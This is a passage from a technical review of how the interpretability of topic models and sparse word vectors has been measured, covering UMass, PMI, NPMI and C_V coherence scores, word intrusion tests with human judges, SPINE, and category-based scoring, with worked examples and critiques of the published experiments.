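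One bad topic began with "aging, lifespan, globin". The word "aging" occurs in 487 documents, "lifespan" in 122, and both in 53, so this pair contributes log(54/487) = −2.2 to the topic's score. "Globin", a blood protein, never occurs in the same document as either word, so those pairs contribute log(1/487) = −6.2 and log(1/122) = −4.8. The topic scored −357, compared with −167 for a topic about training programs for students.

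Given a random pair of one good topic and one worse topic, the UMass score ranks them correctly 87 percent of the time. Ranking topics by the number of words the model assigned to them, which requires no co-occurrence counts, is correct 79 percent of the time, because small topics tend to be bad. PMI is correct only 64 percent of the time.

Mimno and colleagues also ran a word intrusion test with ten other experts. One chained topic mixed cannabinoids with CXCR4, an unrelated receptor, and eight of the ten still found the planted word "virus". Overall, success at finding intruders predicted which topics were bad less well than topic size did. (The intruders were random words from the corpus, though, which makes them easier to spot than the ones Chang and colleagues used.)

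The researchers then tried to raise the score during training. They modified latent Dirichlet allocation so that assigning a word to a topic also made words from the same documents more probable in that topic. Average coherence clearly rose. But when the experts judged topics without knowing which model had produced them, they marked 13.5 percent of the new model's topics as bad, compared with 16.5 percent of the ordinary model's. That difference could easily be due to chance.

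Unlike PMI, UMass ignores how common the lower-ranked word is, so a topic full of common words can score well just because those words occur in many documents. In the aging topic, "human" occurs in 138 of the 487 documents with "aging", so that pair contributes −1.3. This is better than the −2.2 for "lifespan", even though "human" occurs in 4,347 documents and is hardly specific to aging.

### NPMI and the advantage of rare words

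PMI has the opposite problem, since it gives rare words very high values. In 2009, Bouma proposed dividing it by its largest possible value for a given joint probability, which gives normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\mathrm{PMI}(w_i,w_j)}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

NPMI is −1 for words that never occur together, 0 for words that do so as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that never occur apart. A topic's score is the average over its word pairs. Some hypothetical pairs:

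| Pair | Share of windows with each word | Share with both | PMI | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fairly common words | 2% and 3% | 0.6% | 2.30 | 0.45 |
| Two rare words, always together | 0.2% and 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.21 | 1.00 |
| Common words, together half the time | 2% and 2% | 1% | 3.22 | 0.70 |
| Rare words, together half the time | 0.02% and 0.02% | 0.01% | 7.82 | 0.85 |

If the two words in the first row occurred independently, both would appear in 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06 percent of windows. They share ten times as many, so PMI is log 10 = 2.30. Dividing by −log 0.006 = 5.12 gives an NPMI of 0.45. The second row could come from a corpus of 1,000 windows in which two words occur in the same two windows and nowhere else. They get the highest possible NPMI from only two windows. If they shared only one of their two windows, their NPMI would drop to 0.80.

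Normalization shrinks the advantage of rare words without removing it. In the last two rows, both pairs overlap to the same degree, but the rarer pair still scores higher.

Specialist terms are typically rare and occur in few contexts, so topics made of them tend to have a high NPMI. Hoyle and colleagues found that one of a neural topic model's highest-scoring topics was "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae", with an NPMI of 0.46. "Station, line, bridge, railway, trains", from latent Dirichlet allocation, scored 0.27. In their surveys, fewer raters tended to know the words in topics with a higher NPMI (a correlation of −0.29). A list of abbreviations from company earnings reports had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of 1.6 out of 3, while "medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients" had an NPMI of 0.13 and a rating of 2.8.

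A mycologist would probably consider the spore topic coherent, so a high score for a narrow topic isn't always a mistake. But a model can raise its average NPMI by finding narrower topics, even if its topics are no more coherent to readers.

NPMI is still an improvement on PMI. Lau and colleagues looked at topics that every rater had given the top score. On a scale from 0 to 1, "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" had a PMI score of 0.61, and "college, education, school, student, university" had only 0.38, because its words are much more common. Their NPMI scores were almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.57.

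In 2013, Aletras and Stevenson published the first large test of NPMI on topics, *Evaluating Topic Coherence Using Distributional Semantics*. They collected ratings for 100 topics from each of three collections: New York Times articles, newsgroup messages and genomics papers. The raters were university staff and graduate students, and only those from medical and biomedical departments rated the genomics topics. After removing careless participants, the researchers had 26, 24 and 12 raters for the three collections, respectively. With Wikipedia as the reference corpus, the rank correlations with the average rating were 0.71, 0.73 and 0.73 for PMI and slightly higher for NPMI, at 0.74, 0.76 and 0.76.

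### A program that takes the intrusion test

Lau and colleagues also wrote a program to replace the judges of the 2009 word intrusion test. For each of the *N* words on display, including the intruder, it computes how strongly the word is associated with the others:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\log\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)P(w_j)},\quad \mathrm{CP1}(w_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_j)},\quad \mathrm{CP2}(w_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)}$$

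CP1 and CP2 are sums of conditional probabilities, one in each direction. A ranking support vector machine learns to weight PMI, CP1 and CP2 so that the planted intruder ranks as the word that fits least. Training it requires no human answers, because the researchers already know which words they planted. A second version of the program replaces PMI with NPMI.

In 2009, the eight judges of a topic saw slightly different sets of words, so the program could also get some sets right and others wrong. Its share of correct answers is an automated model precision. Lau and colleagues compared this share with the judges' share but didn't compare individual answers, so the program may fail on the same topics as people without making the same mistakes.

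They also tested the direct scores against their own ratings from Mechanical Turk. They estimated the probabilities from 3.3 million Wikipedia articles and 1.2 million New York Times articles. They computed every correlation twice, once with each of the roughly 900 topics as a data point and once with the average over each model's topics, which leaves nine data points per corpus.

| Computed score | Human measure | Wikipedia, single topics | Wikipedia, whole models | New York Times, single topics | New York Times, whole models |
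|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated intrusion with PMI | Model precision | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Automated intrusion with NPMI | Model precision | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Average PMI | Ratings | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Average NPMI | Ratings | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| UMass formula, window counts | Ratings | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

These are Pearson correlations, computed with a reference corpus from the same source as the topics. When Lau and colleagues swapped the two reference corpora, the whole-model correlations for automated word intrusion fell to between 0.75 and 0.84.

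For single topics, they concluded that the best rating scores had reached human performance and that automated intrusion was somewhat below it. But they measured human performance differently for the two tasks. For ratings, they correlated one rater with the average of the others, which gave 0.62 and 0.63. For intrusion, they collected more answers, split each topic's judges into two groups, and correlated the groups' success rates, which gave 0.74 and 0.77. A group of about ten people is more reliable than one person, so they held the intrusion program to a higher standard. This may explain the different conclusions as much as any difference between the programs does.

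### Why averages agree better than single topics

NPMI's correlation with the ratings of Wikipedia topics is 0.64 for single topics and 0.90 for whole models, although the data and the score are the same. To see why, suppose that the human measure *h* and the computed score *s* of a topic are

$$h=m+t+e,\qquad s=m+t+f$$

Here *m* is the average quality of the model that the topic comes from, *t* is how much better or worse this topic is than the model's average, and *e* and *f* are unrelated errors. People make errors because there are only eight of them, and the score makes errors because co-occurrence is not the same as meaning. If the errors have equal variance, the correlation over single topics is

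$$r_{\text{topic}}=\frac{V_m+V_t}{V_m+V_t+V_e}$$

where each *V* is a variance. Averaging over the *n* topics of a model divides the variance of everything that differs from topic to topic by *n*, but leaves *V*_m as it is:

$$r_{\text{model}}=\frac{V_m+V_t/n}{V_m+(V_t+V_e)/n}$$

If *V*_m is 0.05, *V*_t is 0.55 and *V*_e is 0.40, the correlation over single topics is 0.60. With 100 topics per model, the correlation over models is 0.93, about what Lau and colleagues found. Quality differs much less between models than between topics in this example, but averaging makes the errors even smaller than the differences between models.

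The increase depends on *V*_m. If all the models were equally good, *V*_m would be zero, and the correlation would be 0.58 with or without averaging. So a high whole-model correlation among very different models does not guarantee that the score can pick the better of two similar ones.

Averaging also removes only errors that vary randomly from topic to topic. It did not help PMI on the Wikipedia topics, where the correlation was 0.53 for single topics and 0.49 for whole models, probably because PMI tends to give rare words higher scores. If one model's topics generally use rarer words than another's, the error is in the same direction for most of its topics, so averaging does not remove it.

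Nine data points are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.90 over nine models has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 0.98. Even that interval is too narrow, because the nine are three kinds of model in three sizes each and are not independent.

The whole-model correlation is the one to use for choosing between models, but hiding a model's bad topics from users depends on the correlation for single topics. That correlation is 0.64, which means that NPMI accounts for only about 40 percent of the variance in the ratings. Researchers mostly wanted to compare models, and the strong whole-model results helped make NPMI the standard. Hoyle and colleagues found that 26 of 40 papers on neural topic models used it, but when they repeated the human experiments, the results cast doubt on whether it still worked for such models.

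### C_V: comparing words by their associations

Two words can be related even if they rarely occur together. Röder, Both and Hinneburg (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*, give the example of two competing car brands, which few documents mention together but which both occur with "road" and "speed". Aletras and Stevenson had already used such indirect evidence by giving each top word a list of its associations with all the top words of the topic and measuring how similar the lists were. This raised the correlation with ratings to between 0.76 and 0.80 on their three collections.

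The C_V score of Röder and colleagues builds on this:

1. Slide a window of 110 words over Wikipedia and count in how many windows each word and each pair of words occurs.
2. For each top word, make a vector of its NPMI with every top word of the topic, including itself. (A word's NPMI with itself is 1.)
3. Add up the vectors of all the top words.
4. Compute the cosine between each word's vector and this sum, and average the cosines.

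$$C_V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_j\Big),\qquad \mathbf{v}_i=\big(\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_1),\dots,\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_N)\big)$$

A topic might consist of "road", "speed" and the names of two car brands. If the brand names have an NPMI of 0 with each other and every other pair has 0.5, the average NPMI is 0.42, but C_V is 0.89 because the brand names have the same associations with "road" and "speed".

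C_V scores are easy to misread because even ten random words would get about 0.3. If every pair of different words has an NPMI of 0, each word's vector has a single 1, for the word itself, and its cosine with the sum of the vectors is one divided by the square root of *N*, the number of words. For ten words, that is 0.32. Röder and colleagues scored 200 topics from Wikipedia. The best, which began "company, sell, corporation, own, acquire", scored 0.94, and the worst, which began "mark, paul, heart, take, read", scored 0.27.

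Röder and colleagues found C_V by search. They split the existing scores into interchangeable parts, such as the window, the formula for a pair and the way of averaging, and tested 237,912 combinations on six sets of human ratings. Three sets were the 300 topics of Aletras and Stevenson. Two came from the ratings of Lau and colleagues, with about 1,100 short word lists each, and the last had 100 topics about movies. The Pearson correlations, with Wikipedia as the reference corpus:

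| Rated topics | C_V | NPMI | PMI | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Genomics | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| New York Times, 100 topics | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| New York Times, 2009 topics | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia, 2009 topics | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Movies | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

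C_V was selected as the best of 237,912 measures, so some of its lead is luck on these particular ratings. Röder and colleagues checked this by repeating the search with one set of ratings left out at a time. The search picked C_V again in three of the six cases and a close variant in the other three. In the three cases where it picked C_V, the correlation on the omitted set is a fair test. C_V's correlation was higher than NPMI's by 0.05 and 0.07 on the two sets of 2009 topics, and the two measures tied on the 100 New York Times topics. C_V's advantage therefore seems real but modest.

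Part of C_V's advantage over NPMI comes from its longer window. The NPMI column uses windows of ten words, as in 2010, but NPMI also does better with windows above 50 words. With the best settings, its average rises to 0.69, which closes about half of the gap to C_V.

UMass does badly here, and its results elsewhere conflict. Aletras and Stevenson reported a correlation of −0.40 on the genomics topics. Röder and colleagues got 0.51 on the same topics when they counted word co-occurrences in the genomics papers themselves. A negative correlation would mean that people prefer topics whose words rarely share a document, which is hard to believe. The two groups prepared the texts differently, and Röder and colleagues replaced the 1 in the formula with a tiny constant, so a detail of this kind probably explains the difference.

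The reference corpus can matter as much as the formula. For the newsgroup topics, C_V's correlation with the ratings was 0.67 when Röder and colleagues counted word co-occurrences in the newsgroup messages and 0.86 when they used Wikipedia, which is far larger and cleaner. But for the genomics topics, PMI did better with the genomics papers (0.62) than with Wikipedia (0.48), probably because Wikipedia has too few passages about specialist terms to give reliable counts.

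## Intrusion tests on sparse word vectors, 2012 to 2020

While coherence scores spread among topic-model researchers, people working on word vectors adopted the older intrusion test, which uses human judges. A dimension of a word vector ranks the whole vocabulary, just as a topic does, so researchers can use its top words in an intrusion test. In all the tests run between 2012 and 2020, sparse dimensions were easier to understand than dense ones, but the size of the difference depended heavily on how the researchers ran the test.

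### Non-negative sparse embedding and the new intruder rule

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) applied the test to word vectors in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. Their method starts from a table of co-occurrence statistics with one row **x**_i per word, and rebuilds each row from a few learned directions **d**_j:

$$\min\sum_i\Big(\big\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{d}_j\big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j a_{ij}\Big)\quad\text{with } a_{ij}\ge 0,\ \lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert\le 1$$

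The weights *a*_ij are the new vector of word *i*. The objective is almost the same as the sparse coding objective that Faruqui and colleagues used three years later, except that the weights here can't be negative, so a word can have a property to some degree or not at all.

Subramanian and colleagues justify requiring non-negative values with studies in which people listed the properties of things. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention the erratic weather and the large bridges, but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty. The requirement also makes dimensions easier to interpret. If values can be negative, two unrelated groups of words can be at opposite ends of a dimension, and a list of the words with the highest values shows only one group.

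Later researchers mostly built their test items by the same rule. They took the top four or five words of a dimension and added an intruder that ranked in the bottom half of that dimension but in the top 10 percent of another.

In an example from Faruqui and colleagues, the top words of a dimension are "naval, industrial, technological, marine". The intruder is "identity", which ranks in the bottom half of this dimension and is a top word of another, along with "relationships" and "connections". Judges see all five words, so a random guess is right one time in five. A judge can pick out "identity" without seeing what the other four words have in common, because it is the only one that can't be an adjective.

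The second half of the rule, that the intruder must be in the top 10 percent on some other dimension, excludes very few words. In the 2009 experiments, the equivalent condition kept out words that judges might reject just for being rare. But a word vector has hundreds of dimensions, and if 300 of them were independent, the chance that a word misses the top 10 percent on all 299 others would be 0.9²⁹⁹, which is practically zero. So the intruder is close to a random word from the bottom half of the dimension being tested. One item in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2016) is "poisson, parametric, markov, bayesian, stochastic, jodel". Jodel is an aircraft company, and a judge who has never heard of it might pick it for that reason alone.

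### The first comparison of dense and sparse versions

Faruqui and colleagues made sparse versions of four sets of dense vectors, including GloVe and word2vec. They took the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each dense set and each sparse version, which gave 100 dense items and 100 sparse ones. Three judges answered every item, and their accuracy averaged 57 percent on the dense items and 71 percent on the sparse ones.

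The paper's table shows that the increase from 57 to 71 percent is in accuracy, although the text describes it as an increase in agreement between the judges. Agreement rose from 70 to 77 percent. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

These agreement figures add little to the accuracies. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, two independent judges who are each right 57 percent of the time will agree on 0.57² + 0.43² = 51 percent of items. At 71 percent accuracy, they will agree on 59 percent. Using these as the chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.39 for the dense items and (0.77 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59) = 0.44 for the sparse ones, nearly the published values. Higher accuracy alone would have raised agreement by about 8 points, and observed agreement rose by 7, from 70 to 77 percent.

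The gain in accuracy is probably real, since it is about twice its standard error even if one counts the three answers to an item as a single answer. But the experiment tested only the 25 highest-variance dimensions, which are less than 1 percent of a sparse vector with 3,000 dimensions and half of a dense vector with 50. It therefore provides little evidence about a typical sparse dimension.

### SPINE, an autoencoder with explicit sparsity losses

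SPINE, by Subramanian and colleagues, is a close forerunner of the autoencoders that researchers now train on language models. It has an encoder and a decoder, but its input is a word vector. The researchers trained it on the vectors of 15,000 frequent words and gave it 1,000 hidden units, each of which becomes one dimension of the new vectors. The encoder replaces negative activations by 0 and activations above 1 by 1. Training minimizes

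$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_h\max(0,\rho_h-\rho^*)^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\sum_h z_h(\mathbf{x})\big(1-z_h(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of words, *z*_h(**x**) is the activation of unit *h* on the word with vector **x**, and ρ_h is the unit's average activation over all words. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the average sparsity loss, penalizes units whose average activation exceeds a target ρ*, which the researchers set to 0.15.

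A unit could meet this target with an activation of 0.15 on every word, which would not be sparse. The third term, the partial sparsity loss, discourages this by penalizing activations between 0 and 1. An activation of 0.15 adds a penalty of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.13, while activations of exactly 0 or 1 add none. A unit with an average activation of 0.15 therefore has the lowest penalty when it is fully on for 15 percent of the words and off for the rest. At comparable reconstruction error, adding this term made the vectors 22 percent sparser for GloVe and 67 percent sparser for word2vec.

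Subramanian and colleagues also tried an ordinary L1 penalty, which depends only on the sum of the activations. Suppose there are four words and two units. If one unit is fully on for all four words and the other is always off, the activations sum to 4. They also sum to 4 if each unit is fully on for two words, although only this second arrangement distinguishes between the words. With a target of 0.5, the average sparsity loss is 0.25 for the first arrangement and zero for the second. In their experiments, the L1 version had lower coherence scores at the same reconstruction error.

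The researchers used the automatic coherence measure of Lau and colleagues to choose SPINE's settings. The settings with the highest coherence led to poor reconstruction of the vectors and poor results on language tasks. The researchers therefore limited the reconstruction error and chose the most coherent settings within that limit.

For the intrusion test, they compared SPINE with the original dense vectors and with the method of Faruqui and colleagues, which they also ran with 1,000 dimensions. They sampled 300 of the 1,000 dimensions at random for each sparse method and used all 300 dense dimensions. Each item had four top words and an intruder. Three workers on Mechanical Turk answered it, and the majority answer counted (a random one of the three if all differed). All figures are percentages of items:

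| Starting vectors | Measure | Dense | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Majority answer correct | 23 | 28 | 68 |
| GloVe | At least two workers agree | 76 | 74 | 83 |
| GloVe | All three agree | 22 | 21 | 47 |
| word2vec | Majority answer correct | 26 | 42 | 75 |
| word2vec | At least two workers agree | 77 | 79 | 91 |
| word2vec | All three agree | 18 | 28 | 48 |

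Agreement between judges is poor evidence that a dimension is coherent. Workers who guessed at random would all agree on 4 percent of items, and at least two would agree on 52 percent. On the dense dimensions, workers agreed much more often than that, but their majority answer was right barely more often than chance, so they must often have agreed on a wrong word, as the 2009 judges did with "taxis". In the GloVe list "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational", for example, many people would pick out "kashmir" whatever the intruder was. Careless workers who always click on the first word would also agree with each other.

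### Why the same method scored 28, 42, 71 and 77 percent

SPINE's lead over the dense vectors is too large to be due to sampling error. Its lead over the other sparse method is harder to interpret, because that method did much better in other experiments. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, tested the other method on vectors from FastText, another program for learning word vectors, and also used Mechanical Turk workers.

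| Experiment | Dimensions tested | Dense | Faruqui and colleagues' method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | 25 with highest variance per set | 57 | 71 | |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 300, random for sparse vectors | 23 | 28 | 68 |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 300, random for sparse vectors | 26 | 42 | 75 |
| Templeton, FastText | Random | 31 | 77 | 80 |

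All four rows give percentages for items with five words. Several differences in the set-up probably contributed:

- **Size.** Faruqui and colleagues recommend 3,000 dimensions for vectors of this length, and Templeton used that number. Subramanian and colleagues used 1,000, and they found that SPINE's own dimensions became more interpretable with 2,000 or more.
- **Tuning.** Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings for coherence. For the older method, they kept the recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for performance on a word similarity task.
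- **Scoring.** A majority vote raises good scores. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time and wrong answers spread evenly and independently over the other words, the majority answer is right 72 percent of the time. At chance level, voting makes no difference.

The dense vectors show how much the set-up matters. Faruqui and colleagues and, later, Subramanian and colleagues both tested GloVe and word2vec, which scored about 25 percent in the later experiment. If they had scored the same in the earlier one, the other two sets of vectors would have needed about 89 percent to bring the average to 57, which is hard to believe. Testing only high-variance dimensions, or using more careful judges, may have raised the earlier scores. Accuracies are reasonably safe to compare only within one experiment.

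### Did interpretability cost anything?

Researchers also tested whether the sparse vectors were still useful. In most of their tasks, a simple classifier used the average vector of the words in a text to predict, for example, whether a movie review was positive. Word similarity tasks instead checked whether words that people rate as similar had similar vectors.

Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the dense ones across seven tasks and four sets of vectors. But the sparse vectors were ten to twenty times as long, which gives a classifier more features to use. Faruqui and colleagues also tried two cruder methods that make vectors sparse without lengthening them. The average score fell from 71.0 to 69.0 with one and 69.8 with the other, so some of the 4.2 points probably came from the extra dimensions.

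Sun and colleagues found that the number of dimensions had a much larger effect on accuracy in analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what?" Accuracy was 74 percent with their dense word2vec vectors, 67 percent after sparse coding into 3,000 dimensions, and 29 percent after sparse coding into 300.

SPINE beat the original GloVe vectors on all six classification tasks but beat word2vec on only three. It did worse than both on word similarity, where the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.65 for GloVe and from 0.68 to 0.63 for word2vec. With 2,000 or more units, the dimensions became more interpretable, but Subramanian and colleagues report a severe loss on the language tasks. In the extreme case, where every word has its own dimension, the dimensions are perfectly clear but the vectors no longer show that any two words are related.

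Templeton's results show most clearly which tasks sparse vectors handle worse than dense ones. Sparse vectors with an average of 20 non-zero entries classified movie reviews slightly better than the dense originals (86.5 against 85.4 percent) and classified questions about equally well (84.0 against 84.2 percent), but accuracy on analogies fell from 88 to 20 percent.

Sparse vectors with about 127 non-zero entries reached 50 percent accuracy on analogies. When Templeton rebuilt dense vectors from them, accuracy rose to 83 percent. The sparse vectors therefore still contained most of the necessary information, but comparing them directly by angle did not use it. With 20 non-zero entries, rebuilding raised accuracy to only 33 percent, so much of the information had been lost.

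Sparsity therefore reduces performance only a little when a trained classifier can learn which dimensions matter, and much more when a task depends on exact distances between vectors. The loss also depends on the method. Sun and colleagues added an L1 penalty to word2vec's training objective instead of converting finished vectors. Their vectors, with 300 dimensions and 90 percent zeros, reached 70 percent accuracy on the analogies. On SimLex-999, a demanding word similarity test, they had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the dense version.

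### Finding the senses of an ambiguous word

An intrusion test starts from a dimension and checks whether its top words belong together. It can't show whether a word is active on all the dimensions it should be. "Bat" needs one dimension for animals and another for sports, but if the sports dimension is missing, every existing dimension can still pass. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test that starts from the word instead.

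They first explained why a single vector might contain several senses. In their mathematical model of text, the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately an average of the vectors its senses would have as separate words, weighted by each sense's share of the word's occurrences. To check this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words, learned vectors for these, and compared them with the predicted averages. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with ten merged pairs, and still 0.77 with 30,000, which covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary.

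Sparse coding can then try to split the average into its parts. Arora and colleagues used about 2,000 directions, which they call discourse atoms, with at most five per word. The atoms for "tie" were close to these words:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The last atom looks like a mistake, and the researchers say the last one or two often are. When they allowed more than five, many of the extra atoms matched no sense, because contributions with small weights are hard to tell from noise. They also removed about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless, either because a great many words used them or because no words were close to them.

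The test uses 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses from WordNet, and college students described each sense by eight related words. A program or a person gets a word and a "police lineup" of senses, some of which belong to other words, and has to pick out all the true ones. The lineup for "bat" includes the true sense "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark" and the false sense "whereby legal court law lawyer suit bill judge".

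The program picked four senses from each lineup of 20. It was right on 65 percent of its picks and found 75 percent of the true senses, while random picks would give about 18 and 20 percent. It did about as well as graduate students who were not native English speakers. When non-negative sparse embeddings replaced the researchers' own vectors, the two figures were 25 and 28 percentage points lower.

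Unlike plain intrusion, the test by Arora and colleagues measures the share of true senses found, which falls when a sense is missing. They found 2,000 atoms too coarse for WordNet's fine distinctions, so their program also compares each sense with the word's full vector, and the score therefore does not rate the atoms alone.

### A distance ratio instead of judges

Sun and colleagues wanted to keep the intrusion items but do without the judges. If a dimension is coherent, its top words should be close to each other and far from the intruder. For each dimension *i*, they compute the average distance from the intruder to the top five words, and divide it by the average distance between those five:

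$$\mathrm{DistRatio}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\mathrm{InterDist}_i}{\mathrm{IntraDist}_i}$$

The distances are Euclidean distances between the word vectors, and *d* is the number of dimensions. At a ratio of 1, the intruder is no farther from the top words than those words are from each other. The three dense models scored between 1.07 and 1.12, Faruqui and colleagues' method scored 1.24, Sun and colleagues' own vectors 1.39, and non-negative sparse embedding 1.55.

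The ratio is quick enough to compute for every dimension, and Sun and colleagues repeated the calculation ten times with new intruders. It also measures how far the intruder is from the other words. If every judge finds the intruder on two dimensions, both get a perfect intrusion score, but their distance ratios can differ.

The distances come from the same vectors that the ratio is supposed to test. If a model wrongly places unrelated words close together, the ratio indicates coherence, but a person would notice the error.

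The ratio also favors sparse vectors for a reason unrelated to meaning. Suppose each top word of a dimension has the value 4 on it and the value 1 on 29 other dimensions chosen at random, with no overlap between words. The squared distance between two top words is 29 + 29 = 58. An intruder with the value 1 on 30 other dimensions is at a squared distance of 16 + 29 + 30 = 75 from each of them. The ratio is √(75/58) = 1.14, even though the top words share only this dimension. In dense vectors with 300 random entries of variance 1, the same value of 4 on one dimension gives a ratio of only about 1.01. This effect could explain some of the advantage of sparse vectors in the published ratios.

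Sun and colleagues didn't compare the ratio with human answers, but later figures allow a rough check. In *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, Xia and Zhu (2023) computed it for dense vectors, Faruqui and colleagues' method and SPINE, getting 0.99, 1.12 and 1.25 for GloVe and 0.98, 1.08 and 1.28 for word2vec. This is the same order as in SPINE's human test. The ratio seems less reliable for smaller differences. For Faruqui and colleagues' method, it is slightly lower on word2vec than on GloVe, although the judges' accuracy was higher on word2vec (42 percent) than on GloVe (28 percent).

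Xia and Zhu also trained SPINE twice and found that the top five dimensions from the two runs overlapped by only 7 percent. Neither judges nor the distance ratio can reveal this, because each run's dimensions may be coherent on their own. (Arora and colleagues had found substantial overlap between the atoms from repeated runs of their method, so such instability is not inevitable.)

### Scoring dimensions against a list of categories

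Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, objected that distances computed from the vectors don't necessarily reflect how people see the words. They had two complaints about intrusion tests as well, namely that they are expensive and that they only show whether a dimension passes or fails. (The second is a little unfair, since the share of judges who find the intruder is a matter of degree, but with three judges it is a coarse one.)

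Their alternative brings in human judgment through a fixed list, SEMCAT, which sorts about 6,500 words into 110 categories such as metals, cooking and art. For dimension *i* and category *j*, the score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_{i,j}=100\times\frac{|S_j\cap V_i(\lambda n_j)|}{n_j}$$

Here *S*_j is the set of words in the category, *n*_j is the number of words in it, and *V*_i(λ*n*_j) is the set of the λ*n*_j words with the highest values on the dimension. The program also computes the score for the words with the lowest values and keeps the higher score. Each dimension gets the score of its highest-scoring category. With the recommended λ of 5, a category of 20 words is compared with the top 100 words of the dimension. If 12 of the 20 are among them, the score is 60.

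On this measure, GloVe's 300 dense dimensions scored close to random vectors, much as they did with SPINE's judges. The category score has three advantages over plain intrusion tests, because it covers both ends of a dimension, labels the concept, and includes words far below the top few. If four metals top a dimension but all other metals are scattered through the ranking, the dimension will score very well on an intrusion test but have a low category score.

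Word categories can show which concepts a dimension mixes. Şenel and colleagues measured how clearly each category's words stand out from the rest of the vocabulary on a given dimension. One GloVe dimension mostly represented sciences, another combined housing, rooms and sciences, and a third was weakly related to many categories. An intrusion test can't distinguish the last two if judges fail on both.

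But the program can only detect concepts on its list. One of Sun and colleagues' sparse dimensions has the top words "hugely, enormously, immensely, wildly, tremendously", which any reader would understand. It would probably score badly, because Şenel and colleagues had removed from SEMCAT any word groups based only on part of speech. The scores also depend on the length of the list. When Şenel and colleagues increased the number of categories from 30 to 110, every set of vectors scored higher, even the random ones, because each dimension had more chances to match something. A follow-up, *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018), used the category score again but added a word intrusion test with people to make the results more reliable.

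### Giving judges a label as a hint

The dimensions in the sparse methods described so far have no names, but Templeton built the dictionary out of words, so every dimension has a label from the start. Its directions are the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words, plus 11 for grammatical properties such as tense. The sum for "carbon" includes 0.79 × "nitrogen", 0.30 × "fossil" and 0.13 × "wood", along with other words and several grammatical terms.

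The standard intrusion test can't evaluate such labels because judges never see them. Templeton therefore ran the test twice, once as usual and once with the label as a hint. One item showed the hint "ant" above the words "beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants". The intruder could be any word from the bottom half of the dimension, without the usual condition about other dimensions. That condition excludes almost no words, so dropping it probably made little difference.

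Without hints, accuracy was 80 percent (95 percent confidence interval 77 to 83). Faruqui and colleagues' method, which learns its directions freely, scored 77 percent (74 to 80). Restricting the dictionary to existing word vectors therefore had no clear effect on coherence. With the labels as hints, accuracy rose to 84 percent, which is about a fifth fewer errors. This effect is modest, and chance alone could produce one at least as large about 4 times in 100.

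A wrong label should confuse judges, so the improvement is some evidence that the labels fit. But the test can't show that a label is precise, because judges only need a hint that separates four related words from a random one, and "animal" would probably work as well as "ant". Templeton found a dimension with the label "shall" whose top words were "henceforth, herein, hereafter, thereof, hereby", and concluded that it stood for a formal and somewhat archaic tone. The label suggests this tone, but Templeton had to read the top words to identify it.

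## Doubts about coherence scores and the arrival of language-model judges, 2016 to 2026

Researchers on topic models mostly stopped paying people to find intruders, though researchers on word vectors continued. The topic-model researchers instead used NPMI to show that their new models had better topics, because it was free and had agreed with human judgments in 2014. From 2016 on, several groups went back to human judges and found problems with both the coherence scores and the intrusion test. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models as judges.

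### Asking for two intruders

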